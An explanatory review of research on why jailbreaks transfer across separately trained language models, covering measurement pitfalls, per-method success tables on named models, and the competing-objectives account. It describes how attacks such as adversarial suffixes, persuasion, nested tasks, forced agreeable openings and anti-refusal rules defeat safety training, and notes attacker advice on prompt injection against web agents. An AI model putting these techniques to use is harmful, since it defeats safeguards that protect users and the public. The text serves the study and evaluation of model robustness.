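# Why Safety Training Might Share Weaknesses Across Independently Trained Models

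## Safety training, jailbreaks and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train nearly all public chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work only on the model they were written for. Others also work on models from different companies, and researchers call this transfer.

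Companies train their models separately and keep much of their safety work private, so it is not obvious why one prompt can defeat the safety training of several models. The proposed explanations are conflicts between the goals of training, kinds of input that safety training never covered, data that developers share, and similar internal representations of harm and refusal. Choosing among them depends on measurements of transfer, which are easy to get wrong.

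### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (up to many billions of internal numbers) to better predict each next piece of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the piece to be predicted. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests.

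Instruction tuning turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations in which a chat template (a fixed set of markers around each turn) separates the user's words from the assistant's. In safety training, they then train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or use preference optimization, which makes the better-rated of two responses more likely and the other less likely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that these phases overlap in practice and that both rely heavily on the chat template. Safety training is a comparatively small adjustment that comes late, after the model has already learned from pretraining much of the information it should now refuse to give.

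A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. Two developers' tokenizers can split the same sentence differently. The model assigns each token an embedding, a vector of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, using that position and all the earlier ones. The numbers the model computes in this process are called activations, and they depend on context. The word "bank" always has the same embedding, but its activations differ depending on whether the earlier text is about a river or a loan. (Angell and colleagues also use "embedding" for activations from a late layer.) The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can refuse a prompt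 once and answer the same prompt the next time.

### Semantic and token-level attacks

A semantic attack is a jailbreak in readable language that works through its meaning, using a role, a pretext or a fictional frame. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) give two tests for one in *Breaking the Assumptions*. The prompt must be about as predictable to a language model as ordinary prose, and removing any short stretch of tokens must not stop the attack from working.

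Attackers create token-level attacks by searching over tokens. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string called an adversarial suffix to the end of a request. It chooses the suffix's tokens using the model's own gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. Perplexity is a score for how badly a language model predicts a text, and Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

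Some methods mix token-level and prompt-level approaches. AutoDAN uses a genetic search, which recombines and mutates candidate prompts, but it works on readable text. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies it as both token-level and prompt-level, while Pratap and colleagues classify it as token-level. The two papers also disagree about PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. PAIR's prompts are fluent and work through their meaning, so "semantic" seems the better label, even though the search is automated. Whether it is true that "token-level attacks transfer poorly" can therefore depend on which methods are counted as token-level.

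### A prompt, a strategy or a search method

Three different things may carry over from a source model, on which someone developed an attack, to a target model.

Three parts of a jailbreak might transfer between models. The first is the exact prompt, copied token for token. The second is the strategy behind it, such as the same pretext in new words. The third is the search method, which a researcher runs again on the target model to find new prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an attack instance, which is one particular change to a request, from a jailbreaking method, which is a process for producing such changes. It reserves "transfer attack" for cases in which the process ran on a different model from the one being tested.

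These claims differ greatly in strength. If a meaningless suffix works unchanged on two models, both respond similarly to the same odd string, which calls for a fairly specific explanation. If a strategy works on both, perhaps both developers left the same kind of gap. If a search method succeeds on both, each model has some weakness that the search can find, but those weaknesses may have nothing in common.

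A single prompt is a poor test of a jailbreak strategy. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two families of attack on three open models and found that success varied substantially with settings such as the template or the number of conversation rounds. A strategy that seems not to transfer may only have needed a different setting.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found the same confusion in research on safeguards, the filters and monitors that developers place around a model. Researchers can ask whether two safeguards fail on the same harmful request, when the attacker may write a new prompt for each, or whether they fail on the same prompt, and neither answer settles the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that in an earlier version of their paper they measured failures on the same request but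 described them as failures on the same prompt.

### Measures of success and transfer

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under an attack. For transfer, researchers take prompts developed on the source model and compute their ASR on the target. Xu and colleagues also define a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = ASR on the target ÷ ASR on the source

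A ratio near 1 means that the attack works about as well on the target as on the source model, even if it rarely works on either. An attack that succeeds on 5% of requests on both models has a ratio of 1, while one that falls from 90% on the source to 45% on the target has a ratio of 0.5 but is far more dangerous to the target. Reports should therefore give both ASRs alongside the ratio. They should also state how the prompts were selected, because keeping only those that succeeded on the source model sets the denominator to 100%.

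Raw ASR has another defect, which is that models sometimes answer harmful requests that nobody has disguised. The remedy is to subtract the rate on unattacked requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, supply a case in which this matters. Under the most demanding of their three ways of judging responses, GCG reached 34% on a model named Vicuna and 18% on Meta's Llama 2. But Vicuna had already answered 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 none of them. So the attack added 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2, and the order flips. (With 50 requests per model, that is five extra successes against nine. Nobody should lean on it heavily.)

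MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, subtracts a model's rate of unsafe responses without attacks from its rate under attack and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe response rates of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them across eight open-weight models, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The paper leaves open whether those models resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks.

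The source and target models must also get the same number of attempts. If a study allows many tries on the target but only one on the source, much of the transfer it finds will come from the extra tries. A prompt that succeeds with probability p on each independent try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at p = 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times with no attack, and under the demanding judge the model answered half of the requests at least once. To account for repeated tries, Angell and colleagues draw ten responses to every prompt. They measure a jailbreak's strength by the average score of the ten and its success by the highest.

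### What "independently trained" can mean

Two models are strictly independent if nothing that shaped one also shaped the other. Probably no two commercial language models meet that standard. Their developers all draw on the public web, read the same published recipes for safety training, and can use the same public datasets of harmful requests and refusals. Some also train their models on other models' outputs (distillation), and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the possibility that this passes a large model's exploitable defects to the models trained on its outputs.

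Vicuna's developers started from Meta's Llama weights and trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. An attack that transfers from Llama to Vicuna therefore works on models from two organizations, but those models are hardly independent.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats independence as a matter of degree and as a property of a pair of systems. The paper concerns models that write and check software, but its list of what two systems may share also applies here. The list includes training data, the ancestry of the weights, and the training and alignment procedure. Models from different vendors usually have different procedures and perhaps different ancestry, but a difference in vendor is little evidence that their training data differ.

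Models from separate companies make similar mistakes on tasks unrelated to safety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or an architecture, and also when they are more accurate. "Independently trained" is therefore best taken to mean only that the models come from separate organizations and separate training runs, with no common starting weights. Such models can still have many influences in common.

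### How much agreement to expect by chance

When an attack succeeds on many of the same requests on two models, it is hard to tell whether the models are linked. An invented example shows why.

The attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests on model A and on 50 of the same 100 on model B. If the successes fell independently, both models would give way on 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 requests. Now suppose that half the requests are easy to get answered and half are hard:

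| Requests (invented) | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Expected joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 100% | 90% | 50 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 45 |
| 50 hard | 20% | 10% | 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 |
| All 100 | 60% | 50% | 46 |

The totals are unchanged, but the expected overlap rises from 30 to 46. Within each group the two models succeed and fail independently, so all of the extra overlap comes from the same things being easy on both A and B.

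The argument is older than language models. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such versions would fail independently. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this exceeds the square of the average failure rate, which is what independence would predict, by the variance of θ. The excess is zero only if every input is equally hard, which no one expects. Ghanem generalizes this to two systems with different difficulty profiles, whose joint failure rate equals the product of their separate rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. In the invented example that is 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46.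 The covariance can also shrink, and *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee, shows that developing versions by diverse methods makes simultaneous failure less likely.

The usual statistical correction does not remove the effect of request difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, a measure that takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement their overall accuracies predict, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. We can apply the same calculation to attack successes instead of errors. Models A and B agree on 82 of 100 requests (46 joint successes and 36 joint failures) where their totals predict 50, so the score is (82 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.64. This apparently strong link is the same difficulty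 effect, because the correction uses only each model's total and does not account for how hard each request is.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how large the effect can be on real systems. They ran the same attack twice, independently, against one unprotected model, and the two sets of successes correlated at 0.62. None of their 21 pairs of safeguards had a detectably higher correlation. Among the pairs that did not involve a guard model (a separate network that screens prompts and responses), 71% of the association disappeared once they accounted for how hard each request was. On a second model with stronger safety training, difficulty explained only about half as much. Their results suggest that a chance baseline built on totals alone is much too low, though they do not measure transfer between models, because the experiments tested safeguards around one model at a time.

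Adjusting for the difficulty of requests can hide a shared weakness. A request may be easy to get answered because it is barely harmful and most models would answer it anyway, or because two developers trained on the same refusal data and that data skipped the topic. In the second case, the shared difficulty comes from the shared weakness, so a researcher who adjusts for it removes the effect being studied. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from agreement alone. They have to vary a suspected cause while keeping the requests the same.

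### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Every ASR figure depends on a judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Many early papers used lists of stock refusal phrases and counted any response containing none of them as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so a model that stops refusing may give a vague, wrong or incoherent answer, which a phrase list still counts as a success.

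Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a judge recognizes true successes at rate TPR and mistakes failures for successes at rate FPR, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

The error distorts measured transfer more than ordinary ASR because false positives are more common where true successes are rare, which is usually on the target. Suppose a judge catches every real success but also passes 30% of failures. An attack with a true ASR of 60% on the source and 10% on the target will then have measured ASRs of 72% and 37%. The true transfer ratio is 0.17, but the measured ratio is 0.51. Even if the attack failed completely on the target, its measured ASR there would be 30%.

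Translation attacks put a request into a language with little training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on Llama 2, Vicuna and Alibaba's Qwen3, and the measured success rates depended heavily on the scoring method. Phrase matching gave rates of 92%, 100% and 96%, which would suggest a nearly universal weakness. When a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the rates were 2%, 6% and 0%. The researchers read 50 of the Vicuna responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

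That study did not check the demanding judge against human labels, so the judge's low figures are not established either. A judge's strictness can also vary by attack. For an attack that wraps requests in layered fiction, a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes, while the demanding judge reported a 37% success rate. Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six on human-labeled responses, and the best counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. But responses to attacks are still hard to grade. In calibration, the judge that Maple and colleagues chose for the MLCommons benchmark flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations. That rate cannot have held across the whole benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. The calibration set presumably had a larger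 share of difficult cases.

A judge's error rate can also differ between kinds of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense suffixes push models into confused, half-invented answers, which judges more often misclassify as compliance. If so, a lenient judge overstates the success of token-level attacks more than that of semantic attacks, and comparing how well the two transfer requires checking the judge's errors separately for each.

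## How often attacks transfer, by type of attack

In a May 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues ran 13 jailbreak methods directly against ten models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. In a separate transfer test, they built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three targets (Google's Gemma 3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B). Two language models judged the responses, and people settled the disagreements.

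The table gives each method's average transfer ASR and two versions of the transfer ratio. Xu and colleagues published the first, which averages the ratios. The second, calculated from their figures, divides the average transfer ASR by the average direct ASR on the four source models. The two sometimes differ widely, for reasons explained below.

| Method | What it does to the request | Transfer ASR | Average of ratios | Ratio of averages |
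|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Written template plus an optimized string | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewriting | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording, then nesting in a harmless-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Rewriting by a model with a library of strategies | 30.0% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
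| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by another model | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | Reversed text | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| Multijail | Translation | 19.2% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| CodeAttacker | Recasting as a coding task | 18.0% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DrAttack | Splitting into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutated templates | 7.8% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| BON | Random text perturbation | 4.1% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
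| CipherChat | Ciphers | 3.7% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

### Readable attacks that transfer badly

Readability only partly explains which attacks transfer. Persuasive rewriting, at 36%, fits the common summary of jailbreak research that readable attacks transfer and machine-made gibberish does not. But mutated templates are also readable and reached only 8%, and the method with the highest transfer ASR, at 43%, is partly token-level.

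Separate experiments are needed to measure how well optimized strings transfer on their own, because the transfer table includes no attack that uses only an optimized suffix. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists nine methods that search using a model's output probabilities or gradients, including GCG and several of its descendants, but the benchmark includes only one of them, LLM-Adaptive. LLM-Adaptive combines a written template with a string found by search, and Xu and colleagues did not test the two separately. They attribute its transfer to models' tendency to keep going once they have begun with a word such as "sure", and the template alone may be enough to make them begin that way.

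The low figures at the bottom of the table also need careful interpretation. Five of the methods (persuasion, reversed text, translation, coding tasks and ciphers) use no feedback from the model under attack, so the source model does not shape their prompts, and their "transfer ASR" is just the ASR on three particular targets. For ciphers, those targets may have been too weak to decode the prompts, in which case they could not have answered them, whatever the state of their safety training. In the direct tests, ciphers succeeded on 10% to 21% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and on 40% to 50% with the more capable DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Mistral 7B, at 68%, does not fit this explanation.

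Mutated templates are a better example of a readable attack that fails to transfer, because the method adapts its prompts to the source model. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B and 89% with DeepSeek-v3, but only 8% with the target models. One possible reason is that it starts from ready-made prompts. In the research group FAR.AI's report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect copied public prompts to do poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still transfers when someone builds a new prompt around it. Xu and colleagues did not check whether patching explains their result.

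In a random perturbation attack, the attacker scrambles the text repeatedly until some version works. That version may have worked by chance, in which case the same prompt is less likely to work on another model. This could account for much of the drop in average success rate from 18% on the source models to 4% on the targets.

Two of the 12 source–target pairs join models from the same family (Qwen to Qwen, Llama to Llama), and Xu and colleagues give no figures for single pairs, so transfer within a family could be raising some of the averages. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, especially for persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues ran persuasive rewriting on three models and got an average ASR of 52.7% under one judge and 6.7% under another. The 36% in the table is therefore best treated as a rough guide to where persuasion ranks among the attacks.

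### Ratios above 1 and weak targets

Three methods in the table have published transfer ratios above 1. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the prompts worked better on models they were not written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is better defended than the target. A prompt written against a well-defended model may fail on that model but still work on a weaker one.

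That is plausible, but the ratios are large mainly because of how they were averaged. DrAttack, the splitting method, succeeded on 2.5% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or five out of 200. If the prompts built on Claude then succeeded on 20% of requests with the targets, the ratio for that source would be 8. Averaging it with three ordinary ratios of 0.3 would give 2.2, even though the attack did worse on the targets for three of the four sources. The last column of the table avoids this by averaging before dividing, and all 13 methods then have a ratio below 1.

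Reversed text shows that the published transfer ratios are sensitive to individual measurements. Its prompts are the same for every source, so each ratio is the target ASR of 22.9% divided by that source's direct ASR. Xu and colleagues report two different figures for this method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with HarmBench, 26.5% in one table and 5% in another. The average ratio is about 0.7 with the first figure and about 1.6 with the second, and the published value lies between them.

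The asymmetry between strong and weak models also appears in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) studies this attack, which differs from jailbreaking, but measures transfer in a similar way. Injections that worked on the most robust model were roughly a subset of those that worked on weaker models. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, one of the less robust models, worked on other models only 39.1% of the time on average. The paper concludes that an attacker should develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

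Attacks can transfer more often from a strong model to a weak one than the reverse, even if the models share no flaw. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 tasks with a strong model and on 50 with a weak one, and the successes are independent. The models would then share about 5 failures, which is half of the strong model's total but only a tenth of the weak model's. If nearly all of the strong model's failures also occur on the weak one, the overlap is greater than independence predicts, but this could happen simply because some tasks are easier to attack than others on both models.

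Almost any attack will look transferable if the target model is weak enough. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested prompts developed on three large models against six very small ones, with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters, sampling 20 responses to each prompt. Ordinary questions almost never produced an unsafe response, while many jailbreak prompts produced at least a few. The paper proposes running a small model first and treating unsafe drafts as a warning. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the attack transferred or the small model was just weak.

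One study singles out two small models for transfer, but one of them, OPT-125M, is a plain text predictor that Meta never trained to refuse, so a jailbreak has no refusal training to overcome. The study also used harmless questions for comparison instead of the same harmful requests without the attack, so the plain requests might have produced the unsafe text just as well. To show that two models share a flaw in their safety training, a study needs a target model that refuses the plain request.

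### Older and newer models

The direct tests in the survey show large differences between models, and release date explains only some of them. Averaged over the 13 methods, ASR was 59% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 62% on Mistral 7B, both from 2023. It was lower on three newer models, at 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it was 62% on both DeepSeek-v3, released in late 2024, and Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, the same as on Mistral 7B.

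Some methods kept working on the three most robust models:

| Method | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting in a harmless-looking task | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27.0% |
| Steering over several turns | 53.0% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| Recasting as a coding task | 33.0% | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Ciphers | 0.5% | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| Mutated templates | 9.0% | 1.0% | 64.0% |
| Template plus optimized string | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

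The first three rows describe weaknesses that models from three companies shared, at least in the loose sense that the same method could succeed against all of them. Ciphers and mutated templates each worked often on one model and hardly at all on another. The method with the highest transfer ASR was nearly useless here. In the direct tests, it succeeded on more than 90% of requests with six models and on 5% or fewer with the other four. Its 43% in the transfer test must depend a good deal on the choice of targets, which were all open-weight models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

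The broad ordering of the models is more trustworthy than any single figure in these results, which can be far off. The two figures for reversed text on Claude are one example. Another is Qwen2.5-Max, where the template with an optimized string succeeded on 0% of HarmBench requests but 74% of a fresh set.

To test whether the newer models did well only because their developers had trained them on HarmBench, Xu and colleagues trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on the benchmark. ASR fell by an average of 28 percentage points on HarmBench and nearly as much, 26 points, on new requests chosen to have little overlap with it. The two models still had an ASR of 32% on HarmBench, compared with 20% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that exposure to the benchmark helps but cannot explain the whole gap.

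### Measurements on models of 2026

None of the models in that survey is current. The closest thing to a cross-developer transfer test on recent models is the FAR.AI report by Timm and colleagues. In June and July 2026, they assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques and sent them all to the flagship models of four companies. A program put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team did not tune the attacks to any one model, so the test used fixed prompts in which only the harmful request changed. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

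| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The report does not state how many expert attacks were universal on both Grok and Gemini, but the expert column implies at least 116, though perhaps in different areas, because 385 and 231 add up to 616 and there were only 500 attacks. So in 2026, many prompts that work on one company's flagship can also work on another's. This minimum does not show whether the overlap exceeds chance, since independent successes would produce about 178 joint ones. The individual techniques also varied. Some raised the success rate on both models in every area, and others helped in one place and did little or nothing in another.

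The zeros are harder to interpret because Timm and colleagues tested the models through the companies' own interfaces, where filters and monitors usually surround the model. Claude and GPT may have better safety training than Grok and Gemini, or better filters, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. Some attacks may also have worked sometimes on a model that scored zero. The researchers dropped an attack early unless it succeeded on at least half of a sample of eight requests, so one that worked a quarter of the time would not appear in the table. They also excluded every method that searches against a live model, including GCG.

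*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives success rates for one developer's models, which show differences that counts of universal jailbreaks would hide. Persuasion succeeded on 0.42% of attempts with Claude Fable 5, 3.00% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% with Claude Fable 5.1. Fixed obfuscation rarely worked, succeeding 17 times in roughly 50,000 attempts on Fable 5 and 80 times in a similar number on Opus 4.8. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers were the strongest type on both. A newer release can be less robust than an earlier one, and Fable 5.1 was both the newest and the least robust of the three models. Timm and colleagues saw something similar in Grok, where version 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that version 4.3 had, but had as many or more in the other four areas.

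Researchers can test open-weight models without a company's hosted filters. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on three development models, keeping the settings that succeeded most. They then applied the attacks to eight models, including one of the development models, Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the apparent transfer again came from the weak models. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models and by 3.3 points on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They lowered the rate on Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The most successful attacks used role-play, templates, or wrappers that put the request into a structured format.

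Attacks also made the rates of unsafe responses more similar across topics. Without an attack, the eight models gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of requests about violent crime and 20.3% of requests for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all 11 topics fell between 14.8% and 22.7%. Perhaps the attacks get around refusal in general, and so raise the rate most on the topics that models refuse most reliably. But the rates would also become more similar if the judge wrongly marked responses as unsafe about equally often on every topic.

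### The pattern to explain

If companies' models all had the same weakness, the same kinds of attack should work on most of them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of this. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers, then ran each one on ten models and scored the results with a single judge. Twenty of the 30 had an attack success rate of at least 50% on six or more models. Some attacks wrote new prompts for each model, so the results show that many attack methods work across models, but not that the same prompts do.

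Some attacks did not transfer well, even between two models made by OpenAI. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, with six attacks at zero and one at 94%. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 9.1% and resisted half of the attacks completely, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. Attacks that put the request into code or another formal structure averaged 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS 120B. Fang and colleagues guess that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which makes them more vulnerable to these attacks than a more cautious model, but they did not test this.

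An explanation of transfer therefore has to account for why persuasion and nested tasks carry over between companies' models while mutated templates mostly do not, and why two models from the same company can fail on different formats. It also has to allow for differences in how well models are defended, because many attacks unrelated to the source model will succeed against a poorly defended target. Optimized suffixes need a separate explanation because the benchmarks with the best coverage of recent models don't include them.

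## Competing objectives: helpfulness against refusal

A chat model goes through several kinds of training that do not always favor the same response. Pretraining favors text that plausibly continues what came before, instruction tuning favors doing what the user says, and safety training favors refusing harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that some jailbreaks work by creating a prompt for which the first two disfavor refusal, a conflict it calls competing objectives. Nearly every developer trains chat models for all three goals, so nearly every model should have some version of this conflict, which makes it an obvious candidate explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between models.

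Two of their attacks illustrate the idea. One tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless in itself, and developers penalize models for ignoring harmless instructions. A refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text, so pretraining then makes a refusal less likely. The other attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. If the model obeys them, it starts its answer some other way, and is again unlikely to switch abruptly to refusing.

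### The pull of the reference model

The conflict has a simple mathematical form. In a common method of preference training, developers first train a reward model, a network that scores responses in line with human preferences. They then train the chat model to earn high scores without changing too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to choose π so as to maximize

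E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete response. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually the chat model as it stood before this stage. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over training prompts and the responses the model in training gives to them. The KL divergence measures how far that model has moved from the reference, as the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over its responses, and is zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without that penalty, the model could drift toward strange responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

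The best possible solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where exp is the exponential function and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a choice between two responses, refusing and complying, Z(x) cancels:

odds of refusing = reference odds of refusing × exp(reward advantage of refusing / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse or comply, refusing scores 2 points higher, and β = 0.5. The reward multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(4), or about 54.6, so the model refuses 98.2% of the time. Now suppose a jailbreak makes refusal 1,000 times less likely than compliance under the reference model. The reward still multiplies the odds by 54.6, but the model now refuses only about 5.2% of the time.

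| Case (invented, β = 0.5) | Reference odds of refusing | Reward advantage | Final odds | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 2 | 54.6 | 98.2% |
| Jailbreak | 0.001 | 2 | 0.055 | 5.2% |
| Same jailbreak, another model | 0.001 | 4 | 2.98 | 74.9% |

The example assumes that the jailbreak leaves the reward unchanged, but r also depends on the prompt. A good reward model might penalize compliance more heavily when the prompt is an obvious trick, and a poor one might give a refusal a lower reward for ignoring the user's instructions. The formula also describes a perfect optimum on the training prompts. A new jailbreak is usually not among them, so the model's behavior depends on how its training generalizes.

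Even so, the formula helps explain why safety training doesn't fully remove harmful responses. An exponential is never zero, so any response that the reference model could give keeps some probability. The 2026 paper *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* similarly argues that safety training makes existing refusal behavior more likely but leaves the ability to produce harmful text in place. Wei and colleagues also point out that the published objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, includes both a KL term and a term for predicting pretraining text. They conclude that making models larger will not remove the conflict, because it comes from the objective.

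Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict within the reward model itself. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on human judgments of helpfulness, of harmlessness, or of both. The models trained on both goals often did worse than the single-goal models. Of the cases that at least one single-goal model got right, they got 87% right when the task was to prefer simple refusals of offensive requests, but only 33% on a separate set of questions that a model should not answer. Nearly half of the neurons associated with each goal were also associated with the other. When the researchers copied these shared neurons' activations from the two kinds of single-goal model into a model trained on both, the two sets of activations pushed its scores in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the goals interfere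 with each other in training, at least in models this small, but it does not show that jailbreaks exploit the interference.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 30 included the plain request and, as controls, several altered versions of attacks. Their 32 curated requests came from the two companies' red-teaming work, so the companies had already seen requests like these while training their models. GPT-4 wrote another 317 requests, which the team did not look at until they had finished collecting data. They tried only their three best attacks on this larger set. They labeled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, a looser standard than that of the strict judges in later work.

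The two controls matter most for the explanation. One replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and the other reversed the rules against refusing so that they encouraged it.

| Method, on the 32 curated requests | ASR on GPT-4 | ASR on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Required agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Required neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% |
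| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |

Each control has much the same length and layout as its attack, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the difference in success. The two differ in whether the instructions make refusal awkward. The evidence for the opening is weak, with seven successes for the attack and two for the control. The evidence for the rules is stronger, with eight successes against none, and the same pattern appeared on Claude, with five against none.

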